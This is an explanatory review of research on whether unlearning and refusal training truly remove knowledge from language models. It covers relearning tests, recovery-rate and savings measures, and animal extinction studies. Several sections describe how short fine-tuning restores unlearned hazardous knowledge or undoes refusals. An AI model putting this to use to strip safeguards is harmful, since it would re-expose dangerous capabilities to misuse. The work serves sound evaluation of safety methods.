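They tried gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU and training on wrong answers. For the main results, they chose settings that lowered accuracy on material the model was meant to keep by no more than 5 per cent. They retrained each model at six learning rates, measured its accuracy after each of six passes through T, and kept the best result. They also repeated the test with a different choice of V.

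The first two methods clearly lowered the models' accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V came back close to its original level in all three datasets of pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger summarise this with the *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining on T)

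For pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Harsher unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on material the model was meant to keep to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

Retraining the original model as well controls for the practice that T gives in the multiple-choice format. In an invented example, the original model answers 80 per cent of V correctly after retraining. The unlearned model answers 30 per cent correctly before retraining and 72 per cent after it. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90 per cent.

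This rate makes no allowance for guessing. With four options, a model that had lost every fact would still get about 25 per cent right, for a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31 per cent. Subtracting the 25 points from both scores gives

(72 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 47/55

or about 85 per cent. The correction hardly changes a high rate but makes a big difference to a low one, as with the Random Birthdays. There the rate was high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would account for about 25 of those points, so very little had come back.

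Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is fairly superficial and easier to undo than what it learns in pretraining, though they tested only one dataset learned that way. Many unlearning studies teach a model invented facts and then try to delete them, because this gives researchers full control over what the model knows. If Deeb and Roger are right, these studies may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

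A test for hidden knowledge should also detect knowledge that the tester has hidden on purpose. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent right. They then changed only the second half to make it stop answering, which left the stored facts untouched. To make the hiding as specific as possible, they had the model keep the birthdays of other invented people. Its final accuracy was 35 per cent on the people to forget and 82 per cent on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the people to forget to 83 per cent.

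They also tried a model that other researchers had treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching more widely for suitable training settings, they recovered as much from this model as from the untreated one. A tester who tries only one learning rate could easily mistake resistance to training for missing knowledge.

### Why some facts bring back others

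Researchers knew of this effect long before large language models existed. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut trained a small network on a set of associations, then degraded them through later learning. Retraining the network on just a few of the old associations restored the rest. Each connection had a slow weight that stored lasting knowledge and a fast weight that faded. The fast weights could temporarily cancel the damage. James Stone and colleagues later called the effect "free-lunch learning" and proved that it follows from storing many associations in the same weights. The effect becomes more likely as the number of connections grows.

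The arithmetic is simple for a network that gives its answer as w·k, where w is its list of weights and k the list of numbers that represents the question. Take two facts whose questions each have length 1 and overlap by c. The network once had both right, and then something disturbed the weights, leaving errors of e₁ and e₂. Training on fact 1 alone moves the weights only in the direction of its question, and stops when its error is zero. The error on fact 2 is then

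e₂ − c·e₁

If unlearning shifted both answers equally, giving each an error of 1, and c is 0.3, the error on fact 2 falls to 0.7 without any training on it.

Suppose instead that the disturbance was random. When the questions overlap, the errors on the two facts then tend to have the same sign, so retraining on fact 1 lowers the average squared error on fact 2 from 1 to 1 − c², or 0.91. The same training slightly harms a network that never learned either fact. If its weights start at zero and the right answers are unrelated to each other, its average squared error on fact 2 rises from 1 to 1 + c², or 1.09.

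Relearning one fact reduces the error on the others only slightly, but the gains add up. In a network with 100 weights and random questions, relearning 50 facts after a random disturbance halves the average squared error on each of the others.

In 1998, Paul Atkins and Jacob Murre found that networks with a hidden layer recovered untrained answers even when the facts shared no pattern. This addressed a common objection that the network might be generalizing, or working out the untrained answers from a pattern they share with the trained ones. Recovery was greater when retraining had moved the weights further back towards their original values.

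Language models are much more complicated, but *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found the same kind of shared shift in them during ordinary fine-tuning. It also cites a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues in which brief training on a few old examples undid apparent forgetting. Neither result concerns safety training. Deliberate unlearning may be even easier to reverse this way if it pushes all the target facts in one direction.

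### Similar topics and similar sentences

Since Deeb and Roger's experiment, researchers have asked what the retraining data must have in common with the forgotten material. In 2025, Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model then reproduced the passage. A later benchmark, BLUR, sorted retraining texts by how closely they matched the forgotten topic. In the reported results, closer matches restored more of the forgotten material.

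*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with BLUR. The texts differed in length, so some models got more training steps, and BLUR measured recovery at a single point even though recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps and took the best score for each text, the advantage of closely related texts largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues measured recovery by how many words each answer shared with the original model's answer, so some of the measured recovery may just be a return to fluent prose.

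Their main experiment used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a model that had learned the whole set, made it unlearn ten authors, and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained requests for full names, worded much like the test questions, but about authors the model had not been made to unlearn.

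Yoon and colleagues compared the wording by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another. The similarity is 1 minus that count divided by the length of the longer sentence, so "cat" and "cart" score 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The name questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23. The table shows the percentage of forgotten names the models gave in full, in the run for which the paper reports exact figures.

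| Retraining steps | Unlearned model, other questions about the same authors | Unlearned model, name questions about other authors | Never-trained model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The never-trained model had learned about the other 190 authors but not these ten. Its scores of zero show that neither retraining set taught the names in a form it could use, even though the questions about the same authors mention them. With only ten authors, one name changes the score by ten points, but the gap between 0 and 80 per cent is too large to be chance.

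These results show that the outcome of the test can depend on the choice of T. A tester who retrained on the other questions about the forgotten authors and tested on their names would have seen no recovery, even though the names were still in the model. Deeb and Roger's random split avoided this problem for most of their datasets, because the questions in T had the same form as those in V.

This seems to happen because unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrases around the names. The questions and answers all followed a few patterns, and unlearning lowered the probability of those patterns more than the probability of the names. Yoon and colleagues checked this by giving the unlearned model the start of the answer, up to the name. The model then gave the right name about 90 per cent of the time, with no retraining. They also found that training on similar name questions pushed the weights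 in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would have, which is the overlap c in the example above.

Their remedy was to rewrite the forget set in many forms before unlearning it. After 25 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, the model produced 30 per cent of the names when given the opening of the answer, and after further steps it produced none. After 50 steps, retraining on the name questions did not bring the names back either. This resembles extinction in several contexts. But the varied questions had a similarity of only 0.22 to the retraining questions, so the reminder no longer matched what the model had unlearned. A fairer test would vary the retraining questions too.

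Two further experiments dealt with knowledge from pretraining, where the case for wording over topic is weaker. In one, the researchers had Llama 2 unlearn Harry Potter trivia. Retraining it on text about the characters had little effect, even though the text contained answers to five of the ten test questions. Retraining it on trivia about other stories, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised its scores to about the original model's level and sometimes above it. The scores above that level suggest that the trivia also taught the model how to answer such questions. Giving the original model the same retraining, as Deeb and Roger did in their own tests, would have shown how much this contributed.

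In the other experiment, the model unlearned scientific articles, and the test used questions about an enzyme called ACE. Retraining on nonsense sentences built on the articles' grammar restored almost all of the answers after about 24 steps. Retraining on nonsense questions and answers built to match the test restored much less. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the retraining text has to resemble what the model unlearned, rather than the test. But the experiment doesn't separate wording from topic, because the nonsense sentences still contained "ACE" and some of the original wording about it, while the nonsense questions did not.

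Deeb and Roger unlearned plain sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions, yet recovered at least 88 per cent. A reminder can therefore work without similar sentences, although they can make it much stronger.

### Refusals come undone sooner

Yoon and colleagues ran the same name test on models that had learned not to answer. One method trained the model to say "I don't know" about the ten authors, and another, direct preference optimization, trained it to prefer refusing over giving the true answer. They compared these methods with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimization, a milder method that also lowers the probability of the forgotten answers.

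The models trained to refuse stopped giving the names earlier than the unlearned models. But after a few training steps on name questions about other authors, they gave nearly all the names again. The unlearned models also recovered names, but consistently fewer. How quickly a behaviour disappears in training is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stay gone. SCRUB, an unlearning method that trains a model to answer differently from the original model on the forget set, also suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent, and retraining could restore them completely.

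This would be expected if refusal training adds a rule against answering a kind of question but doesn't change the answers the model has learned. Retraining on answers to the same kind of question directly contradicts that rule. Unlearning at least makes the answers themselves less likely.

The difference between unlearning and refusal training may be smaller in practice. TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that retraining recovered little of this kind of knowledge after gradient ascent, but nearly all knowledge from pretraining. Most of the knowledge that worries safety developers comes from pretraining, so unlearned models might resist retraining hardly better than models trained to refuse. Yoon and colleagues did not compare the two on pretrained knowledge.

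The return of V is evidence that unlearning failed, but it is expected after refusal training. In that case, the tester learns how little retraining it takes to get past the refusal.

### Leakage

*Leakage* means that training on T helps a model answer V even if it never learned V. Leakage makes new learning look like recovery, and it can be hard to spot. In WMDP, the full set of questions on dangerous knowledge, two questions about the same program file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee have nearly the same wording. If one is in T and the other in V, retraining on T supplies the answer. Other questions in the set are about what a piece of computer code will do, so training on some of them can improve a general skill that helps with the rest.

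To remove such questions, Deeb and Roger first searched for telltale phrases and cut the questions that tested a skill. They then used a program that measures similarity of meaning to remove near-duplicates, and checked by hand that the closest remaining pairs were about different facts. This reduced 3,260 questions on biology and computer security to 785. Most of the discarded questions were not really duplicates, but losing good questions harms the test less than keeping bad ones.

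Random facts are safer, but not always safe. In an early version of Deeb and Roger's study, the Random Birthdays included a few names that appeared twice with different years, and retraining seemed to recover the birthdays well. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining could no longer recover most of the birthdays after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why a few names with conflicting dates made so much difference, so reading through a list isn't a reliable way to judge whether it leaks.

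The best check is to give the same retraining to a reference model that was never trained on the material. Deeb and Roger did this with a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Some of the six-point difference may be luck, since choosing the best of many training settings tends to favour a lucky one.

A tester can also build this comparison into the recovery rate. Let O, U and N be the accuracy on V of the original model, the unlearned model and the never-trained reference, each after retraining on T. The corrected rate is

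(U − N)/(O − N)

In the invented example, O was 80 and U was 72. If N is 25, the corrected rate is 85 per cent, as before. If N is 40, it is 32/40, or 80 per cent. But if N is 70, it is only 2/10, or 20 per cent, although the uncorrected rate is still 90 per cent. Nearly all of the apparent recovery would then be leakage, and an error of a few points could greatly change the corrected rate because the gap between O and N is so small. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their accuracies at up to 5.5 points, so a tester with an N of 70 should find better questions.

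Pretrained knowledge usually has no never-trained reference model, so filtering the questions is the main protection. A tester who invents the facts can also teach a second model the same questions with the answers to V shuffled. After unlearning and the same retraining on T, each model should return to the answers it originally learned. If both models give the same answers, those answers came from T or from guesswork.

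## Measuring how fast the behaviour is relearned

A tester can also retrain a model on the material that unlearning targeted and measure how quickly the answers return. The model's *savings* are the reduction in training it needs compared with a reference model that was never trained on that material. A model that shows savings must have started with some advantage, which may come from the old learning.

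### How to calculate savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this measure, called savings, in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. After a month, relearning a list still took about a fifth less time than learning it the first time. Savings can therefore detect memories that a person can no longer recall.

The formula is

savings = (n₀ − n₁)/n₀

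where n₀ is the amount of training the reference needs to reach a fixed target, such as 80 per cent correct, and n₁ is the amount the treated learner needs. If a never-trained reference needs 200 steps and an unlearned model needs 140, the savings are 60/200, or 30 per cent. Savings of zero mean that the two learn equally fast, and negative savings mean that the treated model is slower.

Ebbinghaus compared his relearning with his own first learning, and many animal experiments use the same kind of comparison. It is weaker than a comparison with a learner that was never trained, because by the time an animal relearns, it is older, knows the apparatus, and may have become better at this kind of task in general. A language model has usually had a good deal of other training since it first learned the material, and nobody recorded how many pretraining steps it took to learn a particular fact.

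### Rapid relearning

Much of the animal evidence comes from studies of the rabbit's third eyelid, the nictitating membrane, which slides across the eye. Kehoe, Ludvig and Sutton (2014), in *Time course of the rabbit's conditioned nictitating membrane movements*, trained 23 rabbits with a half-second tone that often ended in a mild shock near the eye. The rabbits heard 60 tones a day for 16 days, and by the end the membrane moved about 2.1 millimetres in response to the tone. They then heard the tone without shocks for six days, and after the first day they responded only in brief spells. When the shocks resumed, the responses grew within a day to 40 per cent above their size at the end of the original training.

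Mice relearn a similar response quickly too. Within three extinction sessions, the nine mice in *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice* had dropped to responding to fewer than 5 per cent of the signals. They then took one to three sessions to get back above 50 per cent. But neither experiment compared relearning with the progress of animals that had never learned the response.

Scavio, Ross and McLeod (1983), in *Perseveration of associative strength in rabbit nictitating membrane response conditioning*, did include such animals. They divided 42 rabbits into seven groups, which got between 0 and 240 pairings of tone and shock. After a ten-day rest, six of the groups heard the tone 480 times without shock. All seven groups then got 240 pairings. The table shows how often the rabbits responded in the two training stages. For the groups with no early pairings, the first figure is the rate of random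 eyelid movements.

| Early pairings | 480 tones without shock | Responses in early training (%) | Responses in later training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 2 | 73 |
| 0 | Yes | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 70 |
| 15 | Yes | 3 | 88 |
| 45 | Yes | 20 | 96 |
| 150 | Yes | 45 | 96 |
| 240 | Yes | 67 | 93 |

Fifteen pairings were too few to produce a visible response, but they helped later learning about as much as 240 did. Training can therefore leave savings even when a tester has never seen the behaviour.

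The table also shows that the choice of reference matters. Hearing a tone many times without consequences makes it harder to learn about afterwards, an effect called *latent inhibition*. Rabbits that had heard the 480 tones without any early pairings later responded only 50 per cent of the time, while those with three early pairings responded 70 per cent of the time, a difference of 20 points. Comparing the rabbits that had three pairings with untrained rabbits would miss this difference, because they responded no more often than the untrained rabbits did. The reference for a language model should likewise go through the same refusal training or unlearning as the treated model, since that training may slow later learning.

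Scavio and colleagues conclude that learned associations are relatively permanent. But the three pairings could instead have kept the rabbits attentive to the tone during the 480 trials, in which case the tone's link with the shock need not have survived.

Neither time nor longer extinction has reliably eliminated savings. In *Long-term-memory and extinction of rabbit nictitating-membrane trace conditioning* (1998), all but one of the rabbits tested six months after training had stopped responding, yet after extinction they relearned significantly faster than they had first learned. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* reports rapid relearning in rats after either 2 or 12 extinction sessions. In *Repeated acquisitions and extinctions in classical conditioning* (2006), rabbits went through several rounds of learning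 and extinction and learned faster each time. A second measurement of savings in the same animal therefore partly reflects the effect of the first test.

A treatment that reduces renewal may not slow relearning. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats had learned to work for alcohol. A reminder of extinction reduced the renewal of alcohol seeking, but it did not reduce responding once the rats could get alcohol again. Rats that had gone through extinction were then slower to start, but overall they responded about as often as rats that had not.

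### Slow relearning

Some animals relearn slowly after extinction. Ricker and Bouton (1996) taught rats that a signal predicted food, then put them through extensive extinction. When the food returned, these rats took longer to learn than rats learning about a new signal. Other researchers have found the same with learned fears and taste aversions.

These animals have negative savings under the formula, but some of the old learning must have survived, because extinguished fear and food seeking also return when the context changes. A tester who relied on the formula alone would wrongly conclude that none was left. Relearning that is faster than in a suitable reference is therefore evidence against removal, but slow relearning is not evidence that the behaviour was removed.

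Ricker and Bouton suggested that recent pairings can themselves be part of the context. An animal that has had hundreds of pairings in a row has learned that one pairing tends to follow another. The first new pairing then restores the old context, and the response returns quickly. An animal with only a few early pairings has had less chance to learn this, so the effect of extinction lasts longer. This explanation fits the heavily trained rabbits well, but it doesn't easily explain why others relearned quickly after only 15 pairings. An animal may also relearn slowly because it has stopped noticing a signal that has long predicted nothing.

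The context can also hide savings. In the earlier example with the Rescorla–Wagner equation, relearning in the extinction box took as long as new learning, although half the old association had survived. A tester should therefore also measure relearning with prompts that look different from those used in safety fine-tuning.

Savings can be positive or negative depending on the target score. Suppose a treated model starts at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap to 1 at each step, while the reference starts at 0 and closes 20 per cent. The treated model reaches a target of 0.4 in 2 steps and the reference takes 3, but for a target of 0.9 the treated model needs 19 steps and the reference needs 11.

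| Target | Steps for the reference | Steps for the treated model | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 10.3 | 18.5 | −79% |

The treated model starts ahead but learns more slowly, and the reference overtakes it after about three steps. Reporting both learning curves avoids having to choose one target.

Savings, the faster relearning of a behaviour, can also disappear. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* describes an experiment by Kojima and colleagues on eye movements that adapt to a shifted target. After the adaptation had been reversed, relearning was faster than the first learning, but a block of ordinary trials before relearning eliminated this advantage. When the block was run in the dark instead, without feedback, performance jumped back towards the adapted state.

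The paper explains savings (faster relearning) by two processes, one that learns and forgets quickly and one that does both slowly. If the slow process contributes 0.3 and reversal training has brought the fast one to −0.3, they cancel and the behaviour returns to normal. In the dark, without feedback, the fast process fades first and the old adaptation reappears. During ordinary trials, feedback keeps correcting the behaviour while the slow process decays, until both are at zero.

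### Same outputs, different speeds

One standard for removal is that the model gives the same outputs as a model trained without the material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that meets this standard also relearns the material only as fast as the model trained without it learns it. They trained a small language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. As a reference, they trained a second model of the same design on the English alone.

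The researchers then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both Korean and English text. Training a model to copy another's outputs is called *distillation*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero when their probability distributions are identical, fell almost to zero. The researchers also trained a new network with random weights the same way. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps.

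The bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model, even though their outputs had been nearly identical. The new network, which had copied the same outputs, learned it at about the English-only model's speed, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its earlier weights. The result held at every learning rate tested.

In the language experiment, the bilingual model may have relearned faster simply because it had trained on twice as much text and become better at learning languages. A second experiment, on arithmetic, largely rules out this explanation. The researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The reference model trained for the same number of steps, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems. The model that had once known how to multiply and divide again learned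 faster than the reference model.

These models are tiny by current standards, but the finding matters for any evaluation that compares outputs. Their outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model never trained on the forget set, even on text from that set, although the learned behaviour had not been removed.

### What a new network costs

Training a new network on the outputs of a model that no longer shows a piece of knowledge may be a way to remove that knowledge. A network that learns only from those outputs has little chance of acquiring it. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary methods to make models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each unlearned model into a network with random weights. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and MaxEnt, which makes the model as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

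The new networks relearned the material much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the model still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems and only 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems. The figures for MaxEnt were 1.3 and 80 per cent. Distillation copies whatever remains in the unlearned model's outputs, including any faults in the unlearning.

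Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. In this method, which they call UNDO, the weights become

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ stands for the unlearned model's weights, N for random noise of the kind used to start a new network, α for the amount of damage and β for the scale of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40 per cent of its value and gains noise at 6 per cent of the usual starting scale. The damaged network then learns from the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the material it should keep, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

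More damage made relearning slower, but the repair took longer. To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues scored each model after retraining on the forgotten material:

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned)/(P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Here P is performance on the forgotten material, and "filtered" refers to a model trained from scratch without that material. The score is 0 for a model that resists relearning no better than one given ordinary unlearning, and 1 for one that matches the filtered model. Damage of 0.2 was enough to noticeably improve resistance in the language experiment, while the arithmetic experiment required about 0.55.

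At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. The saving in labels may matter more, because UNDO saves only 20 to 40 per cent of the computation. Developers who already plan to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run would need little extra computation.

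The method did less well on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about two billion weights, to remove knowledge of biology and computer security. It slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test was 4.88 per cent lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between slowing relearning and keeping general knowledge. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but they did not try a longer repair on this model.

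### Relearning single facts

Many things could help a bilingual model relearn Korean, including familiarity with the script and a large vocabulary. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) asked whether having learned a particular fact makes that same fact easier to relearn. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on 576 invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Each fact belonged to one of six types, with eight possible answers per type.

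Copies of the model trained on each fact in three different ways.

| History | What the copy read | Why the history is there |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak also has a registry code | To test the effect of learning the fact |
| Control | Myrorak has a registry code; zoridium is the element of something else | To match familiarity with the name, the answer and the sentence patterns |
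| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak also has a registry code | To match practice at answering this question |

Without the control history, familiarity with the words "Myrorak" and "zoridium" could look like memory of the fact. The wrong-answer history is needed because a model may learn an answer faster if it has already practised the question. Every fact went through all three histories in different copies of the model, so a few unusually easy facts could not favour one history. Zhou saved the copies for comparison only when they had all learned their assigned material well enough.

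All the copies then learned about 3,000 other new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 steps of this training, Zhou taught each copy the correct facts one at a time, using two short sentences per fact. The training and test questions were worded differently, so remembering a sentence would not be enough to answer correctly.

Zhou measured progress by the log-odds of the right answer,

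L = ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is its probability among the eight possible answers. Limiting the comparison to these answers also removes any advantage from learning what kind of word to give. The savings score is the gain in L for the learned history minus the gain for the control, averaged over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. If the learned copy rises from −1.0 to 1.2 and the control from −1.4 to 0.6, their gains are 2.2 and 2.0, and the score is 0.2. The initial lead of 0.4 doesn't count.

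For the 192 facts that Zhou reserved for the final test, the average score was 0.177 nats, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about 1.19. In all three repetitions, the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero.

The copies with the learned history needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the controls to give the right answer a probability of 90 per cent. New facts took 3.7 to 4.0 updates, so the reduction was about 18 per cent of the updates needed to learn from scratch. This percentage is less certain than the score in nats, because the new facts were a separate set and the confidence interval in one repetition included zero.

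Copies with the wrong-answer history had no advantage over the controls (the average difference was −0.002 nats), so practice at the question doesn't seem to explain the savings. However, these copies also had to overcome the wrong answer, which could have cancelled out a benefit from practice. Zhou treats the result as a lack of evidence for such a benefit and doesn't conclude that the histories are equivalent. The same problem would arise with unlearning methods that teach plausible falsehoods, since a model that had kept the true answer could still relearn it slowly because of the false one.

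The copies had not fully forgotten the facts when relearning began. At its smallest, the learned history's lead over the control was still 0.38 to 0.43 nats, more than twice the savings score. Further training did not help, because the lead then grew again without any review of the old facts. Zhou could reduce the lead to 0.09 nats by teaching wrong answers at a higher learning rate, but both histories then fell to the level of guessing and the model became extremely poor at predicting its training text, so a savings score at that point would have been meaningless.

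A remaining lead could affect how quickly a copy improves, even when the score subtracts that lead. Zhou therefore estimated the savings for facts on which the learned history had no measurable lead. The estimates were still positive, but they rely partly on extrapolating beyond the facts where both histories could be compared.

Zhou originally planned to wait until models with different training histories gave practically the same answers, with outputs at most 0.03 apart on a standard measure. They never got closer than about 0.042. But even copies with the same history, differing only in the randomness of training, were at least 0.040 apart on average, so the planned limit would have rejected a match between two models that had never been trained on the behaviour. A tester who wants to know whether a treated model matches a reference should first train several references and measure how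 much they differ.

The advantage was largest after about two updates and had nearly vanished by 16, so a tester who measured only later would have missed it. The savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the intervening training, even as forgetting deepened and then partly reversed, so the amount the model seemed to have forgotten did not predict how easily it would relearn.

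### A forgotten first language

People adopted abroad as young children often lose their first language completely. But adults born in Korea and raised in Sweden or the Netherlands have relearned distinctions between Korean sounds faster than people who had never known the language. The Swedish group showed no such advantage in grammar.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this history in models that turn speech into text. They trained one set of models on German for 8,400 updates, then switched it abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the German part of the original system could use almost none of what the changed network passed to it. It predicted 25.9 per cent of the next word pieces correctly, compared with 25.4 per cent when given shuffled input. In French, the models eventually did as well as ones trained only on French.

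When the models that had learned German before French were trained on German again, they reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only models. Some of this advantage could have come from having learned any earlier language, especially one related to German, so the researchers also trained models on English before French. The models that had learned German first needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than these. The two figures imply that early English alone reduced the steps needed to learn German by less than 2 per cent, so most of the advantage depended on having learned German itself.

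To find which layers the advantage came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the German–French and French-only models' encoders, the 12-layer parts that process the sound. After each swap, they trained the models on some French so the joined layers could adjust to each other, then taught them German. Swapping the first four layers reduced the difference in learning speed more than swapping the middle or last four. These early layers handle basic features of sound, before the network identifies particular speech sounds.

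The researchers say in one place that the advantage disappeared after this exchange, and in another that it shrank by a significant fraction. Either way, most of it seems to come from the early layers. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that these layers resist change because the later layers depend on them. This may not hold for a fact or a refusal in a language model, which could be stored quite differently from the sounds of a language.

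They also kept the learning rate from falling late in training, although the standard recipe for such models lowers it. If it had fallen, the French training might have left traces of German simply because its updates were too small to erase them. Developers often use low learning rates for fine-tuning, so small updates might also explain cases where old learning survives safety training.

### Other causes of fast relearning

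Several things can make a model relearn quickly even if it has kept none of the targeted material.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Familiar format | Train the reference on other material in the same format, as in Zhou's control history |
| Related knowledge | Give the reference equally related knowledge, as Plantinga and colleagues did with English |
| A learning rate that suits one model better | Try a range of learning rates on both models and compare each at its best |
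| A better-conditioned network | Match the amount of earlier training, and compare how fast both models learn something new to them |

Using the same learning rate for both models may be unfair. If the treated model learns best at a low rate and the reference at a high one, testing both at the low rate will produce false savings. Testers also need to reset the *optimizer*, the program that turns errors into changes to the weights. Many optimizers keep a running average of recent changes, which could carry over from unlearning and distort the first steps of relearning. Zhou started a new optimizer for every fact and history.

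Conditioning, in the mathematical sense, describes how evenly training can reduce different parts of an error. Near a solution, each training step multiplies one part of the error by

1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the steepness of the error in that direction. The steepest direction limits how high the learning rate can go. Suppose the steepest has a λ of 1 and η is also 1. If the shallowest direction has a λ of 0.1, its part of the error falls by a tenth per step and takes about 22 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size. If earlier training has raised the shallowest λ to 0.5, the same reduction takes four steps. The second network learns much faster without knowing anything more about the answer.

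To detect this, the tester can teach both models something new to both. In the first example, the reference needed 200 steps and the unlearned model 140. Suppose the reference also needs 200 steps for new material of the same kind, but the unlearned model needs 170. The unlearned model then learns everything a little faster, so 170 is the fairer baseline for the forgotten material. The savings specific to that material are 30/170, or about 18 per cent, instead of 30 per cent. If the unlearned model also needed 140 steps for the new material, there would be no sign that anything specific to the forgotten material remained.

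Psychologists have used the same idea. Weidemann and Kehoe (2003), in *Savings in classical conditioning in the rabbit*, extinguished rabbits' responses to one signal, such as a tone, and measured how quickly the rabbits then learned about another, such as a light. The speed of learning about the light shows how much of the rabbits' speed in relearning the tone comes from faster learning in general. The comparison also helps explain slow relearning, because a model that is slow to learn the new material too may have become harder to train in general.

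For knowledge from pretraining, the only comparison available may be how fast the model learns new material. Invented facts are convenient but may be easier or harder to learn than real ones. Facts about events after the model's training data ended would be closer to the forgotten material, provided the tester matches them to it in length, wording and how easy the answers are to guess.

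## What it means when nothing comes back

If an extinguished response returns, some of the original learning must have survived, but a response that stays away has several possible explanations. The learning may be gone, extinction may have suppressed it more strongly than usual, the test may have been too weak to bring the response back, or the treatment may have left the subject unable to respond. Researchers have reported several ways of stopping fear from returning in animals and people, and most of the arguments about these methods are about which explanation is right.

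### Extinction soon after learning

*Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time* (Myers, Ressler and Davis, 2006) varied how long rats waited between learning a fear and having it extinguished. Rats whose extinction began 24 to 72 hours after learning later showed moderate to strong renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, while those whose extinction began after 10 minutes to an hour showed little or none. The researchers had expected this because connections between neurons can be weakened again only for a short time after they are strengthened.

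Barad (2006), in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, concluded that early extinction erases the fear, while later extinction adds new learning that inhibits it. Barad notes that when extinction began 10 minutes after learning, fear did not return in any of the three ways, and when it began after about an hour, only spontaneous recovery was statistically significant. Barad also cites a drug experiment in which blocking certain calcium channels prevented extinction that began an hour or more after learning, but had no effect on extinction that began immediately. This is good evidence for two mechanisms, but it doesn't show that one of them is erasure.

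In the same year, Stephen Maren and Chun-hui Chang got nearly the opposite result. *Unrelenting Fear Under Stress* (Maren, 2022) describes the experiment. Rats heard 45 tones without shocks, either 15 minutes or 24 hours after learning. Each group had a matching control group that received no extinction. Freezing fell by similar amounts during early and late extinction. Later, however, the rats given early extinction froze about as much as rats given none. Early extinction with more than 200 tones did not produce a lasting effect either.

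Maren thinks the stress of the recent shocks stops rats from learning that the tone is now safe. A shock just before the 24-hour session made that session less effective too, and early extinction lasted when the conditioning was milder. It also lasted when rats were given propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of the stress chemical noradrenaline. The drug might have weakened the memory of the shocks, so the researchers also gave it to rats that had no extinction. These rats stayed as afraid as untreated ones, so the drug probably improved extinction instead.

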